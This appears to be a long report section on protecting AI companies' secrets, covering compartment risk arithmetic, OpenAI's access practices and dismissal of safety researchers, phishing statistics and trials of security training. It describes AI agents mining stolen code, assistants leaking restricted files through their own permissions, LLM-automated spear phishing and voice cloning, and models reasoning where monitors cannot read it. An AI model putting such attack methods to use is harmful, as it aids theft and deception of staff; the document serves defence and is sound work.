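Suppose each person with access to a secret has an independent 0.1% chance each year of being compromised, perhaps because an intruder takes over their account or a rival recruits them. If *n* people have access, the chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 95% for 3,000 people and 5% for 50.

A company with 3,000 employees can't shrink to 50, but it can divide its secrets evenly among 60 compartments of 50 people. An attacker still has a 95% chance each year of compromising somebody, but each compromise exposes only one compartment, so the company loses on average about 5% of its secrets a year instead of 95%.

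This works only if few people belong to several compartments, as the table shows for the same company.

| Compartments each person can reach | People with access to any one secret | Chance that it leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 500 | 39% |
| 3 | 150 | 14% |
| 1 | 50 | 5% |

People often keep their old permissions when they change projects, so a company can return to the broader access shown higher in the table without deciding to. However, a company can get most of the benefit without the level 5 rule. Cutting each person's access from 60 compartments to three lowers the risk by 81 percentage points, and going from three to one lowers it by only nine more.

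The 0.1% figure is invented, and assuming independence leaves out some important risks. For example, one flaw in the company's login system could expose everyone at once. If that has a 2% chance each year, the annual risk is at least 2%, however few people know the secret. Separate keys for each compartment help here, unlike a shorter list of members.

Once only 50 people know something valuable, a rival state will concentrate on them. If that raises each person's risk to 1%, the chance of a leak is about 40%. Still, each person's risk would have to rise to 5.8%, nearly 60 times the original figure, for a leak to be as likely as it was when the whole company knew.

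Finally, people leave and take what they know with them. If ten of the 50 leave each year and the company replaces them, 100 people will know the secret after five years. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit former employees. A company should therefore consider how long an insight will stay valuable before building a compartment around it, since a method that competitors will discover within weeks is hardly worth the effort.

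### Closed projects and open code at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a system called "tenting". Only people the company had "read in" to a project could see its code and data or join its discussions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI had used the system for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* reports that only approved staff could discuss o1 in shared parts of the office.

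A November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by NDTV, described a much more open company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had been warning top executives and the board about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he gave to some board members after an outsider stole details of GPT-4 that year.

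The staff's main complaint was broad access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with read access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Staff had similar worries about the research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people also said that employees often modified internal tools, such as the enclosed environments for testing new models, and that no one consistently checked the changes for security flaws.

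OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations. It said it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work outside the shared repository, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters's sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, and two others said it had begun to change its approach, partly by moving engineers to security.

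The reports from 2025 and 2026 don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI could have had something like level 3 compartments around a few important projects while much of its other code did not meet even the informal standard of level 2. That would be reasonable if the less protected code contained little of value, but only OpenAI can check whether it did.

### Why AI search makes broad access riskier

The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred thieves. A skilled reader who gets through 10,000 lines a day would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to read a repository of 20 million lines. A hundred AI agents each reading ten lines a second would finish in less than six hours. An intruder could also ask the agents which files explain why the latest model costs so little to train.

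The company's own AI tools make this easier, because they already have access and staff use them all day. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI, used one of the company's AI tools to look up executives' travel and meetings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to someone who has no right to see it. If the assistant searches with its own permissions instead of the user's, a researcher could ask an innocent question and get an answer from a document she isn't allowed to open.

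A company can make the assistant search only with the permissions of the person asking. This prevents accidental leaks but makes every unnecessary permission more dangerous. An employee with access to 40,000 documents might have known about only 200 of them, but the assistant can search them all. The company therefore has to remove unnecessary permissions before it introduces the assistant. It can also log questions and should look into unusual patterns, such as a data specialist suddenly asking about ten unrelated projects.

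Permission checks don't work if the company has trained the assistant on its secrets, because the information is then part of the model's weights and any user may be able to extract it. Level 2 calls for reviewing plans to train a model on sensitive insights before training starts, and for keeping that model inside the same security boundary. At level 4, staff who handle insights can't use coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor.

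### The cost in speed

If people make 200 requests like Dr. Chen's each week and each summary takes two hours to write and check, the company spends 400 hours a week on them. That is the work of ten full-time researchers, or 0.3% of a staff of 3,000. The waiting is harder to measure but probably slows research more, since a summary that takes two hours to produce may arrive a week after the question.

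The most serious loss may be the questions that researchers never think to ask. Dr. Chen knew that the recipe existed and that it might depend on her data. Under a system of codewords she might have known neither, and she could have spent months on data that the new recipe made useless. A staff of 3,000 contains about 4.5 million pairs of people who could compare notes. Dividing them into 60 closed compartments of 50 leaves about 73,500 of those pairs, or 1.6%. Most of the lost pairs would have had nothing useful to tell each other, but nobody can know in advance which ones would.

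Reports about OpenAI suggest that restricting knowledge does slow research. One person told the Financial Times that under tenting "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later began to give more people access to the particular things they needed. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported frustrated teams and slower collaboration. Both reports rely on the impressions of unnamed people and include no measurements. OpenAI built o1 under tenting, so strict secrecy doesn't rule out an important advance, but we can't tell whether the company would have finished it sooner without the restrictions.

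In a post on X quoted by NDTV, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. This is a plausible description of the incentives that competition creates, and it fits what the staff who complained to OpenAI's management believed. But "can't" is too strong, because OpenAI accepted some delay when it limited which staff could know about o1, and again in 2026 when it cut its training clusters off from the internet.

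A company that cares only about its lead also has a reason to accept some delay, because a leak would help its rivals catch up. Suppose a leak of its main methods would shorten its lead by three months. If compartments cut the yearly chance of that leak from 95% to 5%, they save an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 months a year, so they are worth having if they slow research by less than 2.7/12, or 22.5%. If they instead cut the chance from 20% to 1%, they save only 0.57 months a year and are worth having only if they slow research by less than about 5%.

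The size of the slowdown is therefore crucial, but none of these sources provides it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the burden is small at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable at level 3, and that levels 4 and 5 are likely to change how a whole organisation works, but they give no figures. Their experts mostly agreed that strict measures are effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense.

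A company could collect some of the missing evidence itself by recording how long people wait for answers and how often two teams unknowingly run the same experiment, then comparing projects before and after they move into compartments. Outsiders would struggle to check the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers. A study of how much secrecy slows research would need much of the same confidential data.

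On present evidence, level 2 is worth adopting for all unpublished research, because the informal rule removes a large part of the risk and slows research little. Formal compartments make sense for the few methods that would help a rival for years. If a company extended them to everything, its researchers would lose many conversations to protect a lot of material that has little value to a thief.

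### Fewer people who can notice a problem

Compartments also reduce the number of people who can spot a danger. Suppose each person who can see a model's design has a 1% chance of noticing a particular safety problem and reporting it. If 3,000 people can see the design, someone will almost certainly report the problem, but if only 50 can, the chance is about 40%. Members of the compartment understand the design better than their colleagues do, which should make them more likely to notice a problem, but their careers also depend more on the project going ahead, which may make them less likely to report it.

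RAND's level 2 sensibly combines need-to-know with whistleblower protection. Staff must be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. This wording is narrow, because a researcher who thinks a new model will be impossible to supervise has a safety concern, and the company may have no security problem. The framework also treats any transfer of insights to an unauthorised person as a breach, whatever the motive, so a worried employee needs the company's permission to ask an outside expert's opinion.

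OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 shows how badly restricting research knowledge can go. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had all campaigned for more caution. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check what a model is planning. Korbak and Balesni were particularly concerned that new designs would do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody could read it.

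*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says he removed the company's secrets from it and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. Meanwhile, Korbak was working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

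On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. The company dismissed all three about a week later.

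OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that OpenAI forgives mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

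The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Korbak's job was to talk to METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem.

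Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. Describing the information publicly might reveal it, but OpenAI could show the evidence to an independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The disappearing messages are weak evidence, because they could hide a leak but are also, as Korbak says, a common security precaution. Marked copies of sensitive documents, which RAND recommends at level 4, might have identified the source of a leaked document without anyone inspecting personal phones. If Wang's account is correct, OpenAI had also neglected the basic task of removing access that an employee didn't need.

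Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the way it acted could discourage other employees from raising concerns. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. The dismissal of Aschenbrenner in April 2024 had already caused a similar dispute. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI accused him of leaking information, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claimed he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board, which the blogger thezvi finds credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If that is true, the protection that RAND includes at level 2 would clearly cover his case.

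Warnings can also fail when they stay inside the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask about the dismissals. Their letter cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

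Companies have begun to give outside evaluators access to information they can't publish. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Only six more people could leak the information under this arrangement. But it excludes model architecture, without which an evaluator will find it hard to check whether a new design hides a model's reasoning.

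In their open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would take little effort to write. They could list the approved evaluators, the subjects staff may discuss and the channel they should use, and refer disputes to someone who doesn't manage the project. Employees could then raise concerns without guessing whether they could be fired for it, and the security team could more easily recognise a real leak.

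## Are people the weak point?

Somebody has to know what is inside each compartment, however small a company makes it. Ladish and Heim considered human operators generally the weakest part of a computing system. Their examples were a developer who falls for a phishing message, a hijacked phone number that receives login codes, and a help desk that resets a password for an impostor. These are different kinds of failure, since in the second the attacker fools the phone company and the employee does nothing wrong.

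### Mistakes, deception and betrayal

An employee can leak a training recipe by accidentally emailing it to the wrong address, by being tricked into sending it to someone posing as a colleague, or by deliberately selling it to a rival. A measure that would prevent one of these leaks may do nothing about the others.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) sorts more than 22,000 breaches into patterns, three of which roughly match these failures.

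| Failure | What the employee wants | Share of breaches | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | To get the job done | Nearly 9% | Safer default settings, fewer permissions, a warning before a file leaves |
| Deception | To help someone who seems genuine | 16% | Logins that a fake site can't reuse, call-back rules, easy reporting |
| Betrayal | To take the data or pass it on | Just under 4% | Vetting, compartments, two-person approval, monitoring |

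Most of the other breaches are intrusions that combine hacking and malware, and some of those also begin with a deception.

The figure for betrayal is probably too high in one respect. It covers all employees who knowingly misuse their access, and in 60% of those cases the motive was convenience, typically when someone emailed company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33% of cases and espionage in 4%, so real betrayal may account for only about 1.5% of breaches. But betrayal is the hardest of the three to detect, because insiders use access that the company gave them, and the figure omits any thefts that went unnoticed.

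Blackmail doesn't fit neatly into the table, because coerced employees know what they are doing but have not chosen to do it. Verizon cites research on almost 270,000 work computers that found about one employee in 500 had opened highly compromising material on a company device. At that rate, a company of 3,000 people would have about six employees whom an outsider might be able to coerce.

### What the 62% counts

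The usual evidence that people are the weak point is Verizon's "human element", which was present in 62% of breaches in the 2026 data and 60% the year before. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) defines these as breaches that could not have progressed without somebody's unintentional involvement, such as answering a call, clicking on an email or visiting a website, which excludes fully automated attacks.

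The security company DomainTools reproduces Verizon's breakdown of the 2025 figure. Credential abuse featured in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23%, errors in 14%, and people opening or downloading malware in 7%. These add up to 76%, more than the 60% total, because one breach can involve several of them, often a phishing message followed by the use of a stolen password.

Credential abuse is the largest component, but we learn the least about employees from it. An attacker may log in with a password stolen from another company years ago. The employee should not have reused it, but the employer could also have required a second factor.

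The share of breaches that involve people depends heavily on the definition. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* put it at 68%, or 76% under the old formula, which included malicious insiders. A year later, Verizon reclassified some ransomware cases and lowered the 68% figure for the same breaches to 61%.

Verizon excluded malicious insiders from the 62% because it used the figure to show how much security training might achieve, and training doesn't make dishonest employees honest. The figure is therefore not evidence for background checks, which are meant to find malicious insiders.

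### Why attackers go after people

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat to algorithmic insights. This means spying through people, using methods such as bribery, extortion, seduction, getting a spy hired and drawing out secrets in conversation. They also judged several routes feasible even for amateurs: exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software packages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of these routes mainly to "human and process failures" by the defender.

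Of the routes that phrase covers, only social engineering always requires the attacker to deceive somebody. Exposed credentials and bad configurations are usually mistakes, and a company that leaves a former employee's account open has a faulty procedure for departures. The ranking is good evidence that attackers will exploit people and procedures, but it doesn't show that employees' judgement is the main problem. It also concerns insights, which leak easily in conversation, rather than weights.

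In her interview with 80,000 Hours, DasSarma said that social attacks would always work best. An attacker can target someone in operations, or a building guard whose device connects to the company's wifi, instead of the people with the most access, who are often the hardest to fool. This makes the number of employees matter more than their average caution. In Verizon's data, the median click rate in simulated email phishing was only 1.4%, but if an attacker emails 100 people who each have that chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 76% (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰).

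Attackers have targeted the staff of AI companies by email. In May 2024 the security firm Proofpoint described a phishing campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. That October, OpenAI reported that a suspected China-based group had emailed its employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file containing malware. OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the messages to work addresses, but a company has much less control over personal email.

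Spies also pose as recruiters. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data involved social engineering, often after the attackers spent a long time building a relationship with the target. Some tried to recruit employees to get inside information. Others asked the target to download and fix some code that contained malware. AI researchers are easy to approach this way because real recruiters contact them all the time, and a coding exercise is a normal part of a job application.

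### AI-written messages and cloned voices

Writing a convincing message to a particular researcher used to take a skilled person some time. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could do this work. Their software searched for public information about each of 101 participants and wrote personalised emails. Of the people who received the AI's emails, 54% clicked on the link, the same proportion as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails.

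Each group had only about 25 people, too few to show whether AI or the experts were slightly better. But the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to attribute to chance, and the AI did as well as the experts with almost no human labour. The models in the experiment are now two years old.

Cloned voices are similarly convincing. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people short recordings of real and cloned voices. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A help desk that identifies callers by how they sound therefore has little protection against cloned voices.

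This effect is harder to find in breaches. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users of its models, and phishing made up 44% of the initial entry methods they had sought help with. Yet phishing was the first step in 16% of breaches, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may raise unskilled attackers' writing to an ordinary standard without making their messages more successful than other attackers' messages.

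That is plausible, but the number can change even if the share stays constant, and the data stop in October 2025. Verizon did see growth in pretexting, in which the attacker talks to the victim live, often by phone. Simulated attacks by phone and text message had a median success rate of about 2%, which is 40% higher than the rate for email, but Verizon had data on only 35 such campaigns. Cloned voices should make pretexting even easier.

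### The case against blaming users

Security researchers have objected to the "weak point" view for more than 25 years. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse made the classic argument in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), based on 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews about passwords at work. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. Adams and Sasse found that many people had more passwords than they could remember and had to keep changing them. Security departments also told staff very little about real threats, so staff guessed at what was dangerous. The rules had produced much of the carelessness those departments complained about.

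Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research went further in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), arguing that ignoring security advice is often rational. He calculated that if American internet users spent one minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth about 100 times as much as all the losses from phishing.

Herley's calculation gives a different result for an AI company. If 3,000 employees each spend a minute a day on such checks for 230 working days a year, that takes 11,500 hours, or $2.3 million at $200 an hour. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the checks would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of losing it by a little over one percentage point. But Herley's argument still applies to individual employees, who give up the time while the company gets nearly all the benefit.

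Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham described a related limit in *The Compliance Budget* (2008). They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and concluded that people will put only so much effort into security before they start taking shortcuts. Seventeen interviews can't show how much effort that is, but the idea explains the convenience cases in Verizon's data quite well. It also explains the research and technical documents found in 3.2% of the uploads to unauthorised AI tools that monitoring software flagged. If effort is limited, each control leaves less of it for the others. A researcher who has logged in again every hour and waited twice for a colleague's approval may have little patience left for a suspicious email.

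The UK's National Cyber Security Centre treats staff as part of the defence. In its phishing guidance, it warns that nobody can spot every fake message, and that people who fear punishment won't report their mistakes. In one of its examples, a financial company with about 4,000 employees received 1,800 malicious emails. Filters stopped 1,750. Staff ignored or reported 36 of the 50 that reached them and clicked on the other 14. Thirteen of those clicks did no harm because the computers were up to date. The last infected a computer, which the company found and cleaned within hours.

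Reporting phishing works well in large groups because one report can protect everyone. Employees reported about 20% of the simulated phishing messages in Verizon's 2024 data. At that rate, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of ten recipients reports a message. The report may still come too late for the first victim, since people who fell for a message typically did so within a minute of opening it.

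These critics accept that people make mistakes and fall for deceptions, but argue that blaming them is unfair and doesn't help. Their argument doesn't extend to betrayal, since complicated password rules aren't what leads an engineer to sell secrets.

### One break-in, explained twice

Verizon describes a common type of attack from 2025. The attackers sign an employee up to many mailing services to flood the inbox with spam. One of them then contacts the employee on Microsoft Teams, claims to be from the help desk and offers to fix the problem. The employee shares control of the laptop, and the attackers use that access to continue the attack.

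The employee let a stranger control a company laptop, which we can call a human error. They could have noticed that the chat request came from outside the company, or called the help desk on its usual number. The obvious remedy is to teach everyone to make these checks.

Poor design is also to blame. The chat program often accepts requests from outsiders by default. The attackers used the operating system's own remote-control tool, which the company had approved, so there was no malicious program to detect. If the real help desk also contacts people unexpectedly and has no agreed way to prove its identity, employees are unlikely to recognise a fake one.

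Both accounts are accurate, but the defences they suggest differ greatly in effect. If attackers contact 300 employees and each has a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. Training that halved each person's risk would only lower that chance to 95%. If the company blocked chat requests from unapproved organisations, none of the 300 would get the message. Sales staff and recruiters would need exceptions, and somebody would have to maintain the list of approved organisations, but most researchers would hardly notice.

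The attackers could then phone instead, and no setting can block every unfamiliar caller. The company could allow remote control only when the help desk starts the session from its own accounts, which would stop the attack even if the employee believed the caller. Training becomes more useful after these changes because employees have fewer situations to judge for themselves.

### From involvement to weakness

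*Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024), by the training organisation SANS, concludes that people are the greatest risk to an organisation because the 2024 figures show they were involved in 68% of breaches. Ladish and Heim similarly argued that training is essential because people are the weak point. The 68% figure alone is not enough to support either conclusion.

Involvement is a very loose standard, and Verizon itself concedes that all breaches involve people to some degree, since people write the faulty software too. A person's involvement also doesn't make them the only cause. In the 2026 data, 62% of breaches had a human element and 48% involved a third party, such as a supplier. These add up to 110%, so at least 10% of breaches had both. If a breach needs both a deceived employee and a careless supplier, fixing either problem would stop it.

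Even when human error contributes to a breach, trying to change people's behaviour may not be the best way to prevent the next one. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Nevo describes how hackers drop USB sticks in an organisation's car park and wait for someone to plug one in. He says this has happened several times at American nuclear sites. Older versions of Windows could start a program automatically from a stick, and in early 2011 Microsoft released an update to stop this. It later reported that infections by malware that used the feature had fallen by more than half within months, although people were presumably just as likely to plug in a stick they found. The update didn't protect anyone who opened a malicious file on the stick themselves. Hardware keys also limit the harm from human error, because an attacker who steals a password through a fake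 site can't log in with it alone.

The last step of the argument, from human weakness to the need for training and background checks, leaves out such changes. In Ladish and Heim's example, the help desk needs a strict rule for resetting passwords at least as much as it needs alert staff.

### Where the claim holds

The claim that people are the weak point is true of mistakes, but not very useful. If 3,000 people each send 40 emails a day and misaddress one in 10,000, the company will misdirect 12 emails a day. More careful staff might reduce that to six. A company does better to assume that mistakes will happen and limit what each one can expose.

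When attackers use deception, whether people are the weak point depends on what the attackers want. Good design can remove most of the risk of a stolen login, with the employee's judgement only as a backup. Design helps much less when the target is an idea, because no setting can stop a researcher from answering a friendly question at a conference or telling a fake recruiter too much about a current project. Compartments limit what each researcher could give away, but within those limits the company depends on the researcher's judgement.

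The claim is strongest for betrayal, even though it is the rarest of the three in the statistics. The cases against Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI both concern engineers whose employers had already given them access. Updates and strong logins don't protect against someone with valid access. An AI company should expect more recruitment attempts than the average organisation in Verizon's data, because one employee may know something that a foreign government would pay millions for.

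Companies should therefore change settings and procedures first wherever that is enough. Employees have limited patience for security demands, and this leaves more of it for watching for approaches that only a person can recognise, such as those from an unusually generous recruiter or a new friend who asks very specific questions about work.

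## Does security training change what staff do?

Ladish and Heim called security training essential, but it is worth employees' time and patience only if it changes what they do. Several large trials have tested anti-phishing training, but there is almost no evidence about the newer espionage briefings that AI companies give.

Most large organisations make staff take an online course once a year, usually videos followed by a quiz. Many also send their staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains what they missed, on the theory that people learn best just after making a mistake. Espionage briefings cover how a spy might befriend, bribe or seduce an employee. Laws and industry standards often require security training, so many companies would have to buy it even if it did nothing.

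### Three trials of phishing lessons

The largest trial took place at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, where 19,789 employees received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The hospital randomly divided the employees into five groups. Employees who clicked saw an ordinary error page if they were in the control group and a lesson if they were in one of the other four. Some lessons were pages to read and others asked questions. Some gave general advice, while others discussed the email the person had just fallen for.

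The trained groups clicked slightly less often, and none of the four lessons was consistently best. Click rates depended much more on the email than on the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a warning about a suspended Outlook account, while almost 31% clicked on a message about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

One reason is that few people studied the lessons. More than half of the visits to a lesson page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons.

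Ho and colleagues also looked at the hospital's compulsory annual course. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it over a year earlier. This is good evidence against a benefit that fades over the year. The study can't rule out a lasting benefit from taking the course once, because it had no group that had never taken the course.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported an earlier trial at a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months from July 2019, 14,733 employees each received eight fake emails. Half of the employees were sent to a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half were not. The group with the training page clicked 3,593 times and the group without it 3,087 times, with roughly 59,000 emails sent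 to each group.

Nobody had to read the page, so we can't tell from this trial what compulsory training would do. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have concluded that the company was catching dangerous emails for them.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. They randomly assigned employees to video lectures with a quiz, the same lectures plus interactive exercises, or no training. Each person then received one fake email within three months. The results cover 12,511 people.

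| Trial | Employees and length | Absolute change in clicks with training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 over eight months | 1.7 percentage points fewer | 9.5% lower odds of clicking |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 over 15 months | About 0.9 points more | 16% more |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511, one email each | 0.7 points more, which could be chance | 7% more, which could be chance |

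The title of Rozema and Davis's paper is stronger than its evidence. For legal reasons, the firm needed most staff to complete their training, so the untrained group had only 462 people. With a group that small, the true effect of training could plausibly be anything from a drop in the click rate of about two percentage points to a rise of three and a half. That range includes the small benefit found at UC San Diego Health, which is probably the best estimate available.

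Even this benefit may have little to do with what the lessons teach. In a smaller follow-up by Lain and four colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), lessons slightly reduced later clicks. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary, an email that only warned people of consequences if they failed again worked just as well. If people mainly need a reminder that phishing exists, a company can give them one in a sentence instead of a lesson.

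### Can better lessons do more?

Training companies report much larger benefits. KnowBe4 (2026), which made the annual course at UC San Diego Health, says organisations can reduce susceptibility to phishing by 79% after a year of training. Its figures come from 42 million fake emails sent to 14.8 million people. The 79% is a relative reduction. The final rate was 4.2%, so the starting rate must have been about 20% and the absolute reduction about 16 percentage points.

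That is roughly nine times the benefit in the hospital's randomised trial. But KnowBe4 compares results before and after training, and other things can change in a year. Employees who click a lot may leave, and the company may send test emails that are easier to spot. At UC San Diego Health, 18.6% of recipients clicked on a fake traffic ticket and 1.85% on a fake login alert. Switching from the first email to the second would have cut clicks by 90% without any training.

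*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of continuous training, has a similar difficulty. New employees at a European holding company and its subsidiaries made a large share of the mistakes until they had completed the compulsory lessons, according to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025). The lessons may have helped, but new employees would have improved somewhat anyway as they learned what the company's normal emails look like.

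Supporters of training also argue that companies use the wrong kind of lesson. At UC San Diego Health, people who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received one but didn't complete it. People who choose to finish a lesson may already be more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who completed the reading-only lessons did no better than those who closed them. However, answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so those who finished the interactive lessons may have been unusually careful.

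The financial technology firm provides a fairer test because the exercises were assigned at random. Of those who had only the lectures, 10.6% clicked, compared with 10.4% of those who also did the exercises. Each group had about 6,000 people, so a 19% reduction would have shown up clearly. The exercises may have helped with the most convincing emails, but that result again depends on the very small untrained group.

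In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 staff at a research university between 2016 and 2020. After allowing for some people always being more likely to click, they estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson that followed made someone 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click the next time. One explanation is that a mistake without consequences makes people bolder.

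The increase almost disappeared when the lesson appealed to people's emotions or instincts and urged them to report suspicious emails. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of the click. Their results are a reason to test new designs in a randomised trial before buying one.

### Twenty people and one attacker

Suppose an attacker emails 20 people at an AI company, and each has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one of them clicks is about 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8%, a slightly larger drop than the hospital achieved, the attacker still gets a click about 81% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the company would have to lower each person's chance to about 0.5%, which is below the click rate for even the least convincing email at UC San Diego Health.

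Small gains help more against mass phishing than against a spy, who may need only one click to get a model's training recipe. If an email reaches 3,000 employees, the same training prevents 60 of 300 clicks, so the security team has 60 fewer laptops to check.

Changes to the email system had a much larger effect in Lain and colleagues' trial. Employees who saw a short warning above the fake emails clicked 64% less often than those who saw none. The same reduction among the 20 people would lower the chance that at least one of them clicks to about 52%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the company put the warnings only on its own fake emails, and some staff may have learned to associate the warnings with tests. A real filter would miss some attacks and flag some innocent messages. Hardware keys would still protect the logins even if all 20 clicked.

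### Reports instead of clicks

Click rates are a poor measure of a company's security. At the financial technology firm, 7.0% of people clicked on test emails that were easy to recognize as phishing and 15.0% on hard ones, so a manager can make a target easier to meet by sending easy ones. Clicks also don't always lead to a break-in, and in Lain and colleagues' trial about 27% of them were not followed by a more dangerous action.

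Reports of suspicious emails are more useful, because the security team can respond to the first one by blocking the sender and removing copies from other inboxes. Lain and colleagues studied a reporting button that the company gave to about 21,000 employees. People kept using it throughout the 15 months, with no sign of fatigue. About 10% of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if a campaign reached 100 people, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

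Employees were right in 68% of their phishing reports. Software filtered out most of the false alarms, so the IT department had to check only about 1.5 emails a day by hand. In the last five months, the reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns totaling almost 29,000 emails. Office workers who used computers all day reported 22% of the fake emails, about three times the rate of shop staff, which is encouraging for an AI company.

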